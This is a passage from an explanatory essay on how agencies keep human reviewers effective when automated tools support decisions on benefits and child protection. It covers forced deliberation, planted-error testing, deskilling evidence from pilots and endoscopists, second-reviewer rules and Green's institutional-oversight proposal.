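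The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

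Forced deliberation more than tripled the detection rate but made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that, in 100 meals, participants who had to deliberate got about five more right among the 25 with wrong advice and about four fewer among the other 75. Forced deliberation is therefore worth using mainly where a wrong output does much more harm than a false override, as with a wrongful suspension of benefits.

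The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is the best one. Participants who did better when the AI's advice was wrong also tended to trust the AI less and like the design less. An agency that let staff choose their preferred screen might therefore end up with one that helps them catch fewer errors. Everyone got better at finding the ingredient, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

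Later tests involving predictions about people are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. A caseworker's task is probably closer to this one than to the meal task, where participants could look at the photograph again.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which some participants predicted a risk before seeing the AI's recommendation, while others saw both together. Contrary to the original researchers' conclusion, it found that those who predicted first came closer to relying on the AI the ideal amount. But they weren't necessarily better at telling which recommendations to follow. Reviewers who judge first may simply give all advice less weight, which helps if they would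 otherwise give it too much.

Reviewers who record a provisional decision before seeing automated advice may also come to value the advice less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and those who recorded a provisional decision first found its advice less useful. The child protection teams in Douglas County reached a provisional decision before opening the score and almost never changed it afterward. Working this way protects families from bad scores, but it also means a team benefits little when the score is good.

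A 30-second wait would add 20 minutes a day for a caseworker with 40 files. Judging before seeing the software's output takes longer, because the caseworker has to do the whole job unaided and then consider the output. This removes most of the time saving that agencies usually want from software. An agency could limit the extra time by requiring caseworkers to judge first only on decisions that would take something away from the claimant.

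### Planted errors

To keep screeners alert to weapons they almost never see, airports use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Because the airport added the image, it knows if the screener misses it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require the method, and airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats.

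An agency could do the same by slipping invented files with known mistakes into the queue. It could then calculate a detection rate, which is almost never possible from ordinary records, and give reviewers feedback they normally lack. The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from the capsule experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which students checked the aid more carefully after seeing it fail early on. But those students learned of the failure almost at once, so an agency could not expect the same effect if it told reviewers about a missed error three months later.

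Testing reviewers with planted errors takes fairly little staff time. Suppose an office of 25 reviewers, each checking 40 files a day, plants one wrong output per reviewer per week. Reviewing the planted files takes less than five hours a week in total. After four weeks the office has 100 results, and if reviewers caught 40 of the errors, the true detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%. An equally precise figure for one reviewer would take about two years, so the method can test a procedure but is poorly suited to ranking staff. Ranking might also teach reviewers to override anything that looks like a test.

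Planting more errors would give faster results but would change the behavior being measured. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an abnormality when software sorts scans so that some lists contain more cancers than usual. Reviewers who often see planted errors may likewise become more likely to reject correct outputs, so an agency should also plant files whose outputs it has verified as correct and count how often reviewers override them.

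Making planted cases realistic is difficult even at airports. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate projected images because some contain visual flaws or show implausible situations, and a screener who can recognise a fake isn't practising the real task. If a benefit claimant is invented, the reviewer has no employer to phone. The agency also has to make sure that no planted decision reaches a real person.

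A more basic limit of planted errors is that an agency can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. It can plant a wrong sum or another person's income, but it can't easily plant a wrong prediction, since nobody can say for certain that an invented jobseeker would have found work. A good result would therefore show only that reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes the agency already worries about.

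### Practice without the system

Reviewers who always work with software may lose the ability to judge a case without it. Bainbridge proposed regular practice by hand as a remedy, but the main studies measure how skills change with automation and don't test whether practice protects them.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, although few practised these skills with all the aids off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one pilot flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

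The researchers also turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and made instruments give false readings. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many didn't go on to find out what. When one altimeter was faulty, five pilots never compared it with the working altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Similarly, a caseworker might think a recommendation looks odd and still not open the record that would show whether it is right.

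Seven pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so the result can't show that practice is useless. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and struggled longer with the false airspeed readings. Paying attention to the automation may therefore matter as much as switching it off.

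In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the same loss of skill at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

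The AI may not have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed before and after, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the extra workload could explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

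Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in a trial in Norway, where 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but showed no significant change afterwards once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial could have missed a modest decline. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it.

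After the Polish clinics introduced the AI, they switched it on and off by date, so the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it. If the AI did erode their skill, working unaided nearly half the time was not enough to prevent it. An agency that gives caseworkers one morning a month without the tool therefore has little reason to expect this to preserve their skill.

Having reviewers decide some cases without the tool may be worthwhile for a different reason. If the agency picks those cases at random, it can compare the decisions with those made using the tool, as in the Wisconsin and Colorado studies, and learn whether the tool helps.

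### Caseloads, second reviewers and equal effort

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, but the evidence for any particular limit is indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate alone and a second after seeing an AI's figure. The AI's figure influenced the second estimate almost as much as their own first one did, whether it made the estimate better or worse, and its influence seemed to grow under time pressure. However, the plant operators in Bainbridge's 1972 example overrode the computer more when they were busy. A cap is also expensive, because an office with 1,000 files a day needs 17 reviewers if each handles up to 60 files, and 25 if each handles up to 40.

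Adding a second reviewer can help or harm, depending on who has to agree. A hypothetical system produces 50 wrong outputs in 1,000. Its two reviewers judge independently, and each catches 40% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct outputs. As in the earlier example, a wrongful suspension counts as ten times as bad as a wrongful payment.

| Rule | Errors left standing | False overrides | Total errors | Harm if each output is a suspension |
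|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 19 | 49 | 319 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 18 | 38 | 56 | 218 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 42 | Fewer than 1 | 42 | About 420 |

If wrongly overriding an output is as bad as wrongly letting it stand, requiring both reviewers to agree on an override is best, and letting either one override is worse than having no review. If the outputs are suspensions, the ranking reverses. Many agencies already have a version of the agreement rule because they require a supervisor's approval for an override. The rule suits decisions where a false override does serious harm, but it is a poor choice for decisions that take away a family's income.

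Real reviewers are less independent than this because they read the same file and see the same score. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second would help, but it would double the staff time.

The argument for making acceptance and rejection equally laborious is based on the interviews in Poland and on arrangements like the Home Office's, where only a rejection needs a reason. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. At 40 files a day, spending two minutes writing a reason for every accepted output would take 80 minutes, and staff would probably start pasting in the same sentence. Requiring a reason for a random tenth of acceptances would take eight minutes. Dropping the written reason for overrides would add no work, but it would remove the record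 that helps an agency find a recurring fault.

An agency could easily test the effect of requiring reviewers to justify accepting automated decisions. It could randomly choose which offices have this requirement, plant the same errors in every office, and compare detection rates and false overrides after six months.

### Institutional oversight

Green doubts that better screens and training can make human review work, partly because of an irony Bainbridge pointed out, that people have to check a machine that outperforms them. Green also argues that even perfect review would leave some tools unjust. For example, a reviewer who corrected every false match would make facial recognition more accurate, which would make it harder to object to the surveillance itself.

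Green therefore proposes *institutional oversight*, which moves the main check from individual cases to the decision to adopt the software. The agency must first publish a written justification that answers two questions.

The agency must show that software should be used in this decision. Some uses, such as predictive policing, may be unacceptable however well they work. For other uses, it depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far rigorous, open tests support the software. Green would rely mainly on a well-tested algorithm for decisions that need little judgement, and would leave decisions that need a lot of judgement to people alone if the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

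The agency must also show that its staff can do the reviewing it plans to rely on, and should assume that review won't work unless the evidence shows otherwise. Green suggests running experiments with laypeople first, because these are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. He also suggests continued monitoring after launch, such as tracking racial disparities in overrides.

The public, or an elected body, then has to approve the justification before the agency can use the software. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have had to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. US state and federal agencies could adapt the process they use to make new regulations, which requires them to publish a proposal and respond to comments.

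A requirement to show in advance that reviewers can cope with a system has the advantage of putting responsibility on the people who chose it. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted, according to Green, that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such a requirement would have directed attention to the decision to buy the system.

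The proposal would be expensive to carry out properly. Distinguishing a 40% detection rate from a 50% one takes about 390 planted errors per procedure. If 5% of outputs are wrong, as they might be in real use, reviewers would have to check about 15,600 files to compare two procedures, which would take about 2,900 hours. Making a quarter of the outputs wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues did, cuts that to about 600 hours, but reviewers would then be more alert to errors than they are in daily work. A national benefits agency could afford either version, but a small town probably couldn't, though it might be able to rely on results from an agency with similar staff and caseloads.

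Delay can also do harm if the software is good. If the Colorado tool did reduce injuries to children, a county that spent two years on approval would have gone without that benefit. Green's default of leaving decisions to people alone assumes that the existing process is safe, which it may not be. It is also unclear how large a software change should require new approval. A rule that delayed repairs such as the Swedish agency's 2023 update would keep bad software running longer.

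It is harder to say whether the public can judge these reports. Green concedes that real public participation in governing algorithms remains an open challenge. Few residents will read a validation study, and vendors and agencies have more time and expertise than most of their critics. The people most affected are often a small and unpopular group, such as long-term benefit claimants. A majority might approve a tool that treats them badly, so approval by vote can't replace legal protection for them.

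Individual review is still needed, and Green doesn't propose to abandon it. A test before launch shows how software and staff perform on average, with the faults present at the time. The Allegheny software went wrong because its live database queries returned zeros. A trial on stored data could easily have missed that fault, and hotline staff protected many families by reading the records. A jobseeker who starts work next month also needs somebody who can act on that fact, however well the tool performs on average. The monitoring that Green wants after launch depends on reviewers too, because an agency without them would have no overrides to track.
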